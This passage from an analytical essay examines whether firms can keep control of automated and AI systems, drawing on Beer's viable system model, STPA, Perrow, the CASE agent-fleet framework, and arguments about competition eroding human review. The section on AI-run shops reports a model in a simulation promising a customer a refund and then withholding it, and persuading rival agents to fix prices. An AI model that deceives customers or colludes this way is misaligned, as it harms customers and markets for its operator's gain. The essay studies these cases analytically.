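Beer also wanted an alarm that bypasses the hierarchy. He called it the *algedonic* channel, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes it as a severity signal that reaches an accountable person unfiltered, because bad news weakens as it passes up the hierarchy. If each of three managers passes on 70 percent of warnings, the person at the top receives about 34 percent of them. The retailer's payment software could message the chief operating officer directly whenever hourly payouts reach twice their normal level. Such alarms have to be rare, or people will ignore them, as Knight Capital's staff ignored the emails about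 the router.

### The same structure at every level

In Beer's model, each operating unit of a viable organisation is itself a viable organisation with the same five functions, and the whole organisation is a unit of a larger system. Analysts can therefore repeat the check for a team, a department and the entire firm.

The kettle loss is a failure of coordination (Two) if an analyst treats the whole retailer as the system, with the refund desk and the pricing team as two operating units, but a failure of outlook (Four) if the analyst treats the desk as the system. Two analysts could therefore name the fault differently and both be right, which is a weakness in a diagnostic tool. Schwaninger and Scheef cite a critic, Amey, who found the model too general. Beer conceded that the boundaries of a viable system are arbitrary, and that he might have counted a different number of functions under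 another scheme.

If every organisation can be made to fit the model, a good fit proves nothing. Analysts can guard against this by choosing the level beforehand and predicting what they will find in the records if a function is missing. If the desk lacks an outlook function, payouts should jump in the fortnight after a price cut and stay flat at other times, and the diagnosis is wrong if they do not.

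### Project Cybersyn

The model's best-known trial took place in Chile between 1971 and 1973, when Beer advised Salvador Allende's government on running the industries it had nationalised. In the Open University's *Developing a VS method through the viable systems model and Viplan*, a Chilean who worked for the national development corporation at the time recalls that Beer arrived with the manuscript of his first book on the model.

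In Project Cybersyn, factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, where software flagged unusual changes. A factory had a set time to solve a problem itself before the alarm went to the next level of management. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to locate shortages and direct the trucks that were still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before its central operations room came into regular use.

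The strike showed that a fast network is useful in an emergency. It did not test the five functions, since officials could have used the same telex machines under any structure. There was also no comparable group of factories without the system, so nobody can say whether it raised output.

Critics have long suspected that the model serves central control. Schwaninger and Scheef cite Ulrich, who argued in 1983 that its "cybernetic logic" leads to people being dominated and incapacitated. Pickering (2004) interprets Beer's aims differently in *The science of the unknowable*. In his account, Beer assumed that the world can always surprise us, and built systems that could adapt to surroundings they could not fully control.

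The same telex line that lets a factory ask for help also lets a ministry watch it, whatever Beer intended. Beer liked to tell how he had thought of the president as function Five until Allende told him that it was the people. He added that a gang of thugs might take over the presidency, as happened in 1973. In a firm, much depends on who sees a unit's figures first and how long the unit has to act on them. In the American factories that Labro and colleagues studied, authority moved to headquarters along with the data, which suggests that Ulrich had reason to worry.

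### How good is the evidence for Beer's model?

According to Walker's *The VSM Guide* (2020), Beer reported efficiency gains of 30 to 60 percent from his consulting work. Walker looked for a small business that had used the model, to ask what it had achieved, but could not find one because most applications were in very large companies. Schwaninger and Scheef know of no published report of a failed application. Consultants probably tend not to publish their failures, so this is weak evidence that the model works.

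Schwaninger and Scheef tried to test the model statistically. They gave a questionnaire to managers and business owners at a congress in Austria and could use 261 of the replies. Respondents answered questions about how well developed each function was in their firm. They also placed the firm's culture on scales such as open to closed and adaptive to unadaptive. The researchers used culture as a proxy for viability.

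Firms with stronger operations, coordination, outlook and policy tended to have a healthier culture. Stronger present management was not linked to a healthier culture, and in small firms it was linked to a worse one. Schwaninger and Scheef suggest that firms now handle present management through teams or networks that the study's questions did not cover.

They conclude that the data support the theory, but the test was weak. The same person described both the functions and the culture, so a contented manager would tend to rate both highly. Every firm in the sample was still in business, so the data cannot show what distinguishes survivors from failures. About six in ten had no function that scored above 3 on a five-point scale, which is hard to square with the model's claim to list the conditions a firm needs to exist. Whether a firm's functions were evenly developed also made no difference,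 although the theory treats serious imbalance as dangerous. A better test would score firms now and see which survive the next ten years. Until somebody does that, firms can reasonably use the model as a checklist but have little reason to reorganise around it.

### Leveson's four steps

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes *system-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, in four steps. Analysts first define the losses a firm wants to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios in which those actions could occur.

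*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates the reasoning with a spacecraft that crashed while landing. Its legs shook as they unfolded, and the computer received a signal that the craft had touched down, so it switched off the thrusters in mid-air. The computer's *process model*, meaning its representation of what it controlled, was wrong. More reliable parts would not have prevented the crash.

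The refund desk has a similar weakness, which its earlier checks did not reveal. The control action to examine is releasing a refund that the payment software has held for 24 hours.

Step 1 is to identify the losses the retailer wants to avoid, which are paying invalid claims and keeping honest customers waiting more than two days. The dangerous condition is sending a refund before anyone could have noticed a fault.

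**Step 2: control structure.** The learning system approves a claim and passes it to the payment software, which holds the refund for 24 hours and then releases it. Reviewers see hourly payouts and can cancel a refund or pause all payments. They work from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Saturday.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a command can be hazardous.

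| Kind of unsafe action | With the release of a refund |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A valid refund stays on hold for more than two days |
| Given when unsafe | A refund goes out although a faulty version of the system approved it |
| Given too early or too late | A refund goes out while a reviewer is still investigating it |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The software keeps releasing a batch after a reviewer has paused payments |

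**Step 4: scenarios.** For each unsafe action, analysts ask how it could come about. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that newcomers may get stuck here, and proposes a formal structure to help them find gaps. One simple method is to go round the control loop and ask what could go wrong at each point. For a refund that goes out when it is unsafe, this gives:

| Point in the loop | Scenario |
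|---|---|
| Information | A faulty update starts on Saturday evening, when no reviewer is on duty |
| Decision | A reviewer sees payouts rise and takes it for a seasonal peak |
| Command | A reviewer pauses the learning system, but refunds already on hold still go out |
| What happens outside | The warehouse has meanwhile sent a replacement, so the retailer no longer owes the refund |

In the Saturday scenario, 38 hours pass before the next shift begins on Monday morning. With a 24-hour hold, all payouts approved in the first 14 hours have gone out by then. If every approval is wrong, the worst case assumed in the earlier loss estimates, the retailer loses 14 × $1,680 = $23,520, which is below the daily cap. The alarm to the chief operating officer does not go off either, because hourly payouts have risen by only about a quarter.

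The payment software worked as intended. Its process model in effect assumes that a refund is sound if nobody objects for a day, but nobody was there to object on Sunday. The retailer can therefore require each refund to be held for at least 24 hours, including four with a reviewer on duty. Saturday evening's refunds would then go out at noon on Monday, 42 hours after approval and still within the two-day deadline.

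Some evidence suggests that STPA finds problems other methods miss. Kim reports in *STPA to Subsea* that Japan's space agency tried it on an unmanned spacecraft. The method found everything in an existing *fault tree analysis*, which traces an accident back through combinations of failures, as well as further scenarios involving software and design errors. However, Leveson and Thomas helped write the study Kim cites, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily prevent more accidents.

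### What each procedure finds

Chin and colleagues' four conditions for being in control are the ability to set and reset goals, a working control loop, enough variety to deal with disturbances, and sub-goals that fit the overall goal. Beer's and Leveson's procedures do well on different conditions when applied to the refund desk.

| Condition | With Beer's model | With STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Analysts see that nobody brings the chief operating officer news that might change the desk's purpose | Analysts take the list of losses as given, and miss any loss that nobody listed |
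| Control loop | Analysts see that reviewers, an auditor and an alarm exist | Analysts find that nobody is watching from Saturday evening to Monday morning |
| Variety | Analysts compare the capacity of whole functions, roughly | Analysts find particular situations in which no available command is safe |
| Aligned sub-goals | Analysts find that price cuts and refunds work against each other | Analysts find this only if they include the pricing system in the control structure |

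Beer's model is quicker to use than STPA. Beer wrote that an experienced user can identify about half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so. In STPA, 20 control actions produce 80 combinations to consider in step 3 alone. The retailer could use Beer's model to decide which parts of the firm to analyse, and then apply STPA to the few actions that could do the most harm.

Both are largely paper exercises. Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will do in practice. A reviewer who has a pause button but hesitates to use it adds to intrinsic variety but not to effective variety, and the retailer can discover that hesitation only by running drills.

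Chin and colleagues also point out that aligning sub-goals usually involves a trade-off. The retailer could prevent the kettle loss by making head office approve every price cut, but the pricing system could no longer match a competitor's price overnight. It would lose less flexibility by subtracting expected refunds from the profit that the system is set to increase. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Di Nucci's *control paradox*, the idea that gaining control in one place may mean giving it up in another.

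### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any analysis could find every dangerous interaction. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, he argued that two properties together make occasional accidents inevitable. *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that one step follows another with little time or slack to intervene.

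According to Perrow, such systems also need contradictory kinds of management. Complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, but tight coupling requires strict central procedures because there is no time for discussion. Extra safeguards may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact.

Researchers of *high-reliability organisations* replied by studying places that should have had frequent accidents but did not, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found that authority shifted with the situation. On a carrier's deck, officers gave the orders in routine conditions, but even the most junior sailor could suspend flight operations if they saw danger. The crews also trained constantly and paid close attention to small errors. The retailer divides authority in a similar way, letting any reviewer on duty pause payments but only a manager restart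 them.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) disagree with both sides. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, they object to narrow definitions, unclear concepts and the confusion of reliability with safety. That last distinction matters for the retailer's payment software, which reliably released every refund after exactly 24 hours but was unsafe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

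Firms may also be unable to copy the carriers because carrier crews practised with equipment that behaved much the same from month to month. Reviewers who have learned how a refund system behaves may have to relearn it after an update.

Perrow's claim is hard to test, because a firm without an accident may only have been lucky so far. A second check of the servers would probably have prevented Knight Capital's loss, and connecting the account limit to the router would have contained it, even though the loss looks like one of Perrow's cases. Designers also choose how tightly to couple a system. A hold on refunds, for example, loosens the coupling but delays payment by a day. A firm can therefore accept Perrow's warning that it will miss some interactions without accepting that a disaster must follow, and it can put some effort into limiting losses whose causes it cannot predict.

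### Cybernetics for fleets of AI agents

In their CASE framework, Telukunta and colleagues extend these ideas to firms that run many AI agents. They argue that a firm needs a different discipline at each scale.

| Scale | Discipline | What the firm has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent | Control theory | Whether the agent stays on its task |
| Several agents that interact | Complex adaptive systems, the study of group behaviour that no single member shows | Whether an error spreads from one agent to others |
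| People supervising agents | Cybernetics | Whether the supervisors can keep up |
| The whole fleet | Reliability engineering | Whether results still justify the agents' autonomy |

When agents interact, the most important quantity is k, the average number of further errors that each error causes. If k stays below 1, one initial error leads on average to 1/(1 − k) errors in total, which is two at k = 0.5, five at 0.8 and ten at 0.9. If k is 1 or more, there may be no limit. Suppose the refund agent wrongly records a customer as a fraudster. The agents that handle deliveries and credit read the record, refuse the customer too, and add notes that seem to confirm the fraud. The retailer can lower k by labelling each entry with its source and setting it to expire.

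Telukunta and colleagues propose an *error budget* for the whole fleet. If the retailer wants 98 percent of its 20,000 monthly decisions to be right, the budget is 400 errors. As errors use up the budget, the retailer reduces the system's autonomy, for example by lowering the $200 limit. The idea is sensible but depends on good measurement. If the system makes exactly 400 errors in a month, an auditor who investigates 400 random claims will find eight errors on average, and by chance usually between three and 14. Those counts would suggest monthly totals from 150 to 700. If the retailer reacts to every monthly figure, it will keep changing the system's autonomy for no reason.

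Telukunta and colleagues also warn that firms which make it very easy to launch agents will end up with more than their supervisors can oversee, because the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. They go too far in concluding that human oversight without special tools is mathematically certain to fail. The law of requisite variety does not prove this, because it allows for blunt responses such as stopping all payments. They also admit that the variety of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate in practice.

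They checked the framework only against public records. They assigned 62 reported incidents to the four levels and found that 82 percent involved more than one level. They also compared the framework with the documentation of 22 software tools and with public descriptions of 35 firms' deployments. None of the tools fully covered interactions between agents, and none of the descriptions showed any sign that the firms managed them.

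Two of their five predictions failed. They expected many incidents to start with interacting agents or with human supervision, but assigned 84 percent to the single-agent level. Their classification rule raised this share because it placed each incident at the first level where a working safeguard could have stopped it. They also expected human supervision to be the weakest level among the deployments, but the weakest was the management of interactions.

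Language models initially sorted the incidents, and the first author settled disagreements. All 35 deployments fell in the lowest of five maturity bands, partly because the scoring treats anything a firm has not published as absent and gives most weight to the weakest level. These checks show that the categories can describe failures, but not that a firm using the framework has fewer of them. Telukunta and colleagues call for trials by independent organisations.

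### A firm with nobody at the controls

Beer and Leveson both assume that a firm has goals and that somebody could steer towards them. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March instead describe a firm as a coalition of people who want different things and never fully agree. Finance wants to pay fewer refunds, and customer service wants fewer complaints. They bargain, settle on vague wording, and deal with conflicting goals one at a time. Spare money and staff, which Cyert and March call *slack*, reduce the conflict between them.

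Firms make most daily decisions by routine. Cyert and March wrote a department store buyer's pricing rules as a computer program, which predicted the price of newly arrived goods to the penny in about 95 percent of a sample. Much of what looked like a manager's judgement was thus already routine long before firms delegated it to learning systems.

A system trained on such decisions learns the bargains along with the rules. Suppose the retailer's clerks are lenient in December, when customer service gets its way, and strict in January, when finance does. If the system ignores the date, it will learn an average that neither department agreed to. If it uses the date, it will reproduce the pattern, possibly long after the departments have settled their differences. The departments would do better to argue this out openly before training begins.

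Cyert and March also explain why a firm can fail to notice a slow decline. People look for a solution when results fall short of a target, but the target itself adjusts to recent results. In a simplified version of their rule, the error rate that managers tolerate next month is halfway between what they tolerate now and what they have just observed:

A(t + 1) = ½A(t) + ½P(t),

where A is the tolerated rate and P the actual one. Suppose both start at 2 percent, the actual rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, and managers investigate when it exceeds the tolerated rate by 0.5 points. The gap never grows beyond 0.2 points, because the tolerated rate follows close behind. After 20 months the error rate has doubled to 4 percent without an investigation. The firm has a working control loop, and it has corrected the goal instead of the result. A written target that managers cannot adjust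 without giving a reason would prevent this.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued, most fully in *Organization and Decision*, that an organisation consists of decisions, each of which becomes a starting point for later ones. In his view, the organisation interprets a manager's order in its own way, like any other event. If a retailer bans goodwill payments, clerks who want to keep customers happy may start recording the same payments as compensation for damaged goods. A learning system trained on those records will overestimate how many parcels arrive damaged.

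Watson and Brezovec present a recent version of this view, calling control a collapsing fantasy. They hold that outsiders can only disturb a social system, and recommend "attunement", which involves observing how the system works and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is very close to what they mean by control, as in their example of the delivery company. They add that if nobody is ever in control, there is no way to distinguish a firm that can reach its goals from one that can't.

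A firm can test whether its managers control an automated process by changing a setting and checking the results against a written forecast. For example, the head of customer service could write down how many more claims should reach the clerks, and what should happen to payouts and complaints, if the limit for automatic payments fell from $200 to $150, and then lower the limit. If such forecasts are usually right, somebody is in control, however indirectly. If they are usually wrong, the desk may still run smoothly out of habit, but its managers cannot count on being able to change what it does when they need to.

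Cyert, March and Luhmann also give a reason to be cautious about switching a system off. If decisions came from routines before the system arrived, switching it off does not hand control back to a manager. The retailer would have to rebuild the routines, including the clerks' informal calls to the warehouse and the truce between finance and customer service. Under Davies's rule, its executives still answer for the results, because they can change the routines.

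## Judging whether competition lets firms keep control

Reviewers, holds on payments and drills require money or time, and a retailer that uses them may have to compete with one that does not. If a rival settles every refund claim in a second and employs no reviewers, customers will probably notice the speed long before they notice the mistakes. A firm may therefore know how to keep control but be unable to afford it.

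### The case that firms will have to let go

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. People would hand over one task after another because machines do each one better or more cheaply. The argument is about whole societies, but much of it starts with firms.

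Once AI systems make faster and better decisions than people about investments, suppliers and stock, requiring a person to approve each decision slows a firm down. A firm that removes the approval gains on its rivals, which then have to do the same or lose business. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall far behind, possibly so far that they cannot compete. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because managers who resist the pressure lose ground to those who give in.

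Firms may keep their reviewers and still lose control. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, which would leave reviewers with formal but not real authority. Returning the work to people also gets harder over time, because firms that expect to automate a job stop training people to do it.

Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work. A firm that wants to cheat customers on refunds needs clerks who will go along with it, and in the die-roll experiments human agents refused to cheat far more often than language models did. A firm that no longer needs clerks loses that check, and it may also spend some of its higher profits on lobbying against the rules that would have restrained it.

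The argument assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques the mechanisms in such accounts, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. The argument also assumes that a human check usually costs a firm more than it saves, but reviewing the doubtful claims at the refund desk, for example, saves the retailer more than three times what it costs.

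### When checking becomes the expensive part

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give a reason to expect that fewer checks will be worth their cost. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

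Suppose a system can decide a claim for 50 cents and a person can review the decision for $1.50. A firm that reviews every decision then pays four times as much per claim as a firm that reviews none. If the system's cost drops to 5 cents, it pays 31 times as much. The difference would hardly matter to a retailer, whose main costs are goods and delivery, but it could ruin a company that settles claims for other firms and charges per claim.

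Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They call it "privately rational" for a firm to use unchecked systems for this work, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm. They also expect fewer people to be capable of checking the work, as firms stop training juniors and as experts record their knowledge in data that trains their replacements.

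Catalini and colleagues also see a commercial reason for firms to keep checking. When anyone can produce plausible output cheaply, customers may pay more for output that somebody has verified and will take responsibility for. The researchers therefore expect verification to become a competitive advantage, with some firms selling guaranteed results. This depends on customers being able to tell a verified result from an unverified one. A hospital can ask for test records when it buys software, but a shop's customers will not ask how it reviews refunds before they buy a kettle.

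The argument is theoretical, and the cost of verification varies greatly between tasks. A firm can settle many refund claims for almost nothing by checking the courier's delivery record, but it may need years to find out whether it hired the right person.

### The case that firms will keep control

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, while control stays mainly with people and organisations. They also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work.

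Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a powerful new AI capability affects the economy only after somebody has built products around it, users have learned them, and organisations and laws have changed. In September 2025 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, used American doctors as an example. Most used AI in some way, but only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor credit malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation with keeping doctors from handing over their decisions.

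They also argue that markets can reward safety. According to a summary of the essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), markets do this in aviation and self-driving cars because it is clear who caused an accident and who has to pay. Social media is their counterexample. Batabyal (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeats their comparison of the cautious Waymo with Uber and Tesla as a sign that caution often benefits firms. Refund desks are more like social media, because a customer whose claim a system wrongly refuses may never learn why.

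*Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan, 2025), a comment on Hadfield and Koh's paper, explains why organisations change slowly. A firm has to tell an AI agent what it wants and make sure the agent tries to do it. Bryan considers it harder for the agent to work alongside other agents and people with their own aims, get information from staff who may prefer to hide it, and win the consent of suppliers, customers and regulators. An agent might negotiate a 20,000-page supply contract that covers more contingencies than any person could understand, but somebody would still have to sign it and might be liable for it.

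Bryan compares firms today to a farmer in 1885. Electric light could reach the farmhouse as soon as there were wires, but the larger gains came from tractors and water pumps. Tractors needed new ploughs, skilled mechanics, grain silos and bigger farms, and many farmers were still waiting for these gains 30 years later. Bryan likewise expects the benefits of AI agents to lag behind their abilities, perhaps by many years.

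Slow adoption gives firms time to build better supervision, but it does not guarantee control, because they may not use that time. Bryan treats the delay as a problem and advises firms to loosen their fixed procedures, including how they approve new software. If he is right about the gains, competition will push firms to remove the obstacles that slow them down.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position. In the 2025 guide they accepted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and said this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, but still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks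 Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they limit the argument from slow adoption to economic effects. An attacker can misuse AI without first reorganising a company, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on building defences against misuse.

The two sides describe the same arrangement but disagree about whether it will last. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that a person answers for. He says AI has shortened the writing, and the other two parts have expanded to fill the time. Catalini and colleagues also describe people setting goals and checking results while machines do the work in between, but they think fewer people will do the checking. The interviewer, political scientist Yascha Mounk, asked why new companies built around AI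 could not replace the human judgement too. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with his critics. The question matters here because new companies have no old procedures to slow them down.

### Two retailers and one review

Suppose the retailer with the refund desk has one close rival. Both use an AI agent that settles refunds and reports suspected fraudsters to a database that other shops consult. At both firms, a person checks each report before the claim closes. Dropping this review has four effects each month:

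- The firm saves $6,000 in wages.
- It answers claims faster, and so wins business worth $4,000 in profit from the rival if the rival still reviews.
- Mistakes cost the firm itself $8,000 in lost customers and time spent on complaints.
- Mistakes cost other people $12,000, mainly honest customers whom other shops then turn away.

The table below shows each firm's monthly profit, with the retailer's first in each cell. It assumes that each firm earns $50,000 when both review, and that neither pays for the harm to others.

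| | Rival reviews | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer reviews** | $50,000 / $50,000 | $46,000 / $52,000 |
| **Retailer drops review** | $52,000 / $46,000 | $48,000 / $48,000 |

The retailer earns $2,000 more by dropping review, whatever the rival does, so game theorists would call dropping it a *dominant* choice. The rival is in the same position. Both therefore drop review, and each ends up with $48,000 instead of $50,000. Kulveit and colleagues describe this trap, in which firms give up control even though each would prefer that both kept it.

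Let c be the cost of review, g the profit that moves to the faster firm, a the firm's own loss from mistakes, H the harm to others, and s the share of that harm the firm has to pay for. Dropping review is dominant when

c + g > a + sH.

In this example, a firm stops gaining from dropping review once s, the share of the harm it must pay for, exceeds (6,000 + 4,000 − 8,000)/12,000, or one-sixth. If the firms had to pay for a quarter of the harm, a firm that dropped review alone would earn $49,000, so both would keep review.

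| Change to the example | Gain from dropping review | Share of harm the firm must pay to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | 17% |
| Customers care little about speed (g = $1,000) | −$1,000 | None |
| Mistakes cost the firm less (a = $5,000) | $5,000 | 42% |
| Speed decides who gets the customer (g = $18,000) | $16,000 | 133% |

In the last row, making the firms pay for all the harm would not be enough. Speed mostly moves profit from one firm to the other, so each firm gains much more from dropping review than the two gain together. A rule requiring review would work better, unless customers value the speed enough to justify the harm.

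The firms' political interests would also change in the third row. In the original example, both retailers would gain from a law requiring review, so they might support it. If mistakes cost each firm only $5,000, each earns $51,000 when neither reviews, and both have a reason to lobby against the law. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about political influence fits this case better than the original example.

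Two firms that compete for years might also keep review without any law. If each drops review for good as soon as the other does, the first to drop it gains $2,000 once and then loses $2,000 every month. A firm that values next month's dollar at more than 50 cents would therefore keep review. But each firm must be able to see whether the other still reviews, which is difficult from outside, and the arrangement becomes fragile with many rivals.

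### Where liability falls short

The strength of a legal duty to pay for harm depends on how likely the firm is to have to pay. If one in ten wrongly reported customers finds out what happened and obtains full compensation, s is 10 percent, below the one-sixth needed.

A firm may also have too little reason to prevent a rare disaster that would cost more than it can pay. Suppose the $12,000 of monthly harm comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of a $12 million loss, such as the agent leaking every customer's records. A retailer worth $1 million can pay at most $1 million, so its expected payment is $1,000 a month, and it still gains by dropping review. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if the insurer charged less to firms that review and could verify that they do. Some risks may be too large for anyone to insure. For those, Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes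 that when an AI system causes a smaller harm of a related kind, its developer should also pay for the larger risk it created.

Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, warns that liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Firms that deploy AI have a similar reason to avoid investigating, because anyone who sues them could use an audit that finds, say, 400 errors a month as evidence. Courts or insurers could counter this by treating missing records as a sign of poor care.

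### What firms report

A survey for the consultancy Avanade covered 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 87 percent said AI projects need faster authorisation if their firm is to stay competitive. Of those, 91 percent said their firm needs more effective ways to approve, monitor and control AI. About four in five of all respondents therefore said both.

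Among companies that had introduced or expanded AI quickly, 25 percent reported losing visibility into, control over or track of agents' permissions, and 46 percent reported security, privacy or compliance problems. Yet 45 percent of respondents included governance and access controls among their highest priorities, while 26 percent included deploying AI as quickly as possible.

Avanade sells AI projects and advice on managing them, so it benefits if executives feel both rushed and poorly protected. The survey is good evidence that managers at large firms feel competitive pressure to speed up approvals. It does not show that firms with slower approval lost business. It also has no matching figure for companies that moved slowly, so it cannot show that speed caused the loss of control.

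Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations that could not tell whether their employees were using unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3 percent in 2025 to 17.6 percent in 2026, and that 21.1 percent could not account for unapproved AI agents. AvePoint, which sells data governance software, commissioned the report. Employees trying out convenient tools could produce this rise even among firms with no competitors.

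Other figures are consistent with slower adoption. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* cites a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which 80 percent of firms reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment. It also cites a Gallup poll in which 38 percent of employees said in late 2025 that their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same as a quarter earlier. These figures concern adoption, but a firm can lose track of its agents long before they affect its productivity.

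### Shops run by AI agents

If firms without human managers could already outcompete ordinary ones, the first examples should be small businesses run by AI agents. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and failed to take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15.

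Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models and better tools had largely ended the loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped much less. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. When Wall Street Journal reporters tried a similar machine in their newsroom, they persuaded it to give away its stock.

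Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, more than any earlier model. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance. In one run, the model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. In a version with competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

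The office shops faced little competition and had friendly customers, some of whom enjoyed tricking the agent. Models have also improved a great deal since, so the shops' results cannot establish whether a firm run by AI would beat an ordinary retailer. But they show that a slower procedure can raise a firm's own profit when its system makes expensive mistakes.

The simulation suggests a problem that better models may not solve, because an agent that withholds a refund makes money for its firm at the customer's expense. In the two-retailer example, more capable systems would reduce a, the firm's own loss from mistakes, but might not reduce H, the harm to others. Firms would then have more reason to drop review as the systems improved, and whether they kept it would depend more on liability.

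### Observations that would separate the two views

Both views allow for some firms losing control and others keeping it, so individual scandals and successes are weak evidence for either. The two views differ more clearly about what happens across markets and over time.

| What to observe | If competition erodes control | If firms can keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Lower, and falling faster, where firms have close rivals | Similar under strong and weak competition, and higher where mistakes are costly |
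| Firms that cut review | They gain customers and keep them | They lose the gain after incidents, claims or higher insurance premiums |
| New firms built around AI | They grow without adding human checks | They add checks as they take on larger customers and riskier work |
| Liability rules | They weaken as firms that rely on AI grow richer | They hold or tighten after visible harm |

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is a better measure of control than the share of decisions they review. A firm under competitive pressure can keep approving every decision while spending less time on each, and its review rate would stay the same. A low review rate doesn't prove that a firm has lost control either, since the firm may have stopped checks that found nothing.

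Comparing branches of a single shop chain is a fairer test of competition's effect than comparing competitive and uncompetitive industries, which also differ in firm size, profit and regulation. The branches all use the same system and written policy, but only some have a competitor across the street. If reviewers in those branches miss more planted errors than reviewers in the others, and the gap widens after a competitor automates, competition is the likely cause.

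The European Union's oversight duties for systems used in recruitment begin in December 2027, and they will let researchers test the effects of liability and regulation. Researchers could measure how carefully multinational firms review such systems in Europe and elsewhere, starting well before that date. If review improves only in Europe, and the firms there do not lose business to less careful rivals, the rules will have made careful review commercially viable. If the European reviewers sign more forms but catch no more errors, the firms will have gained only formal authority over the systems.
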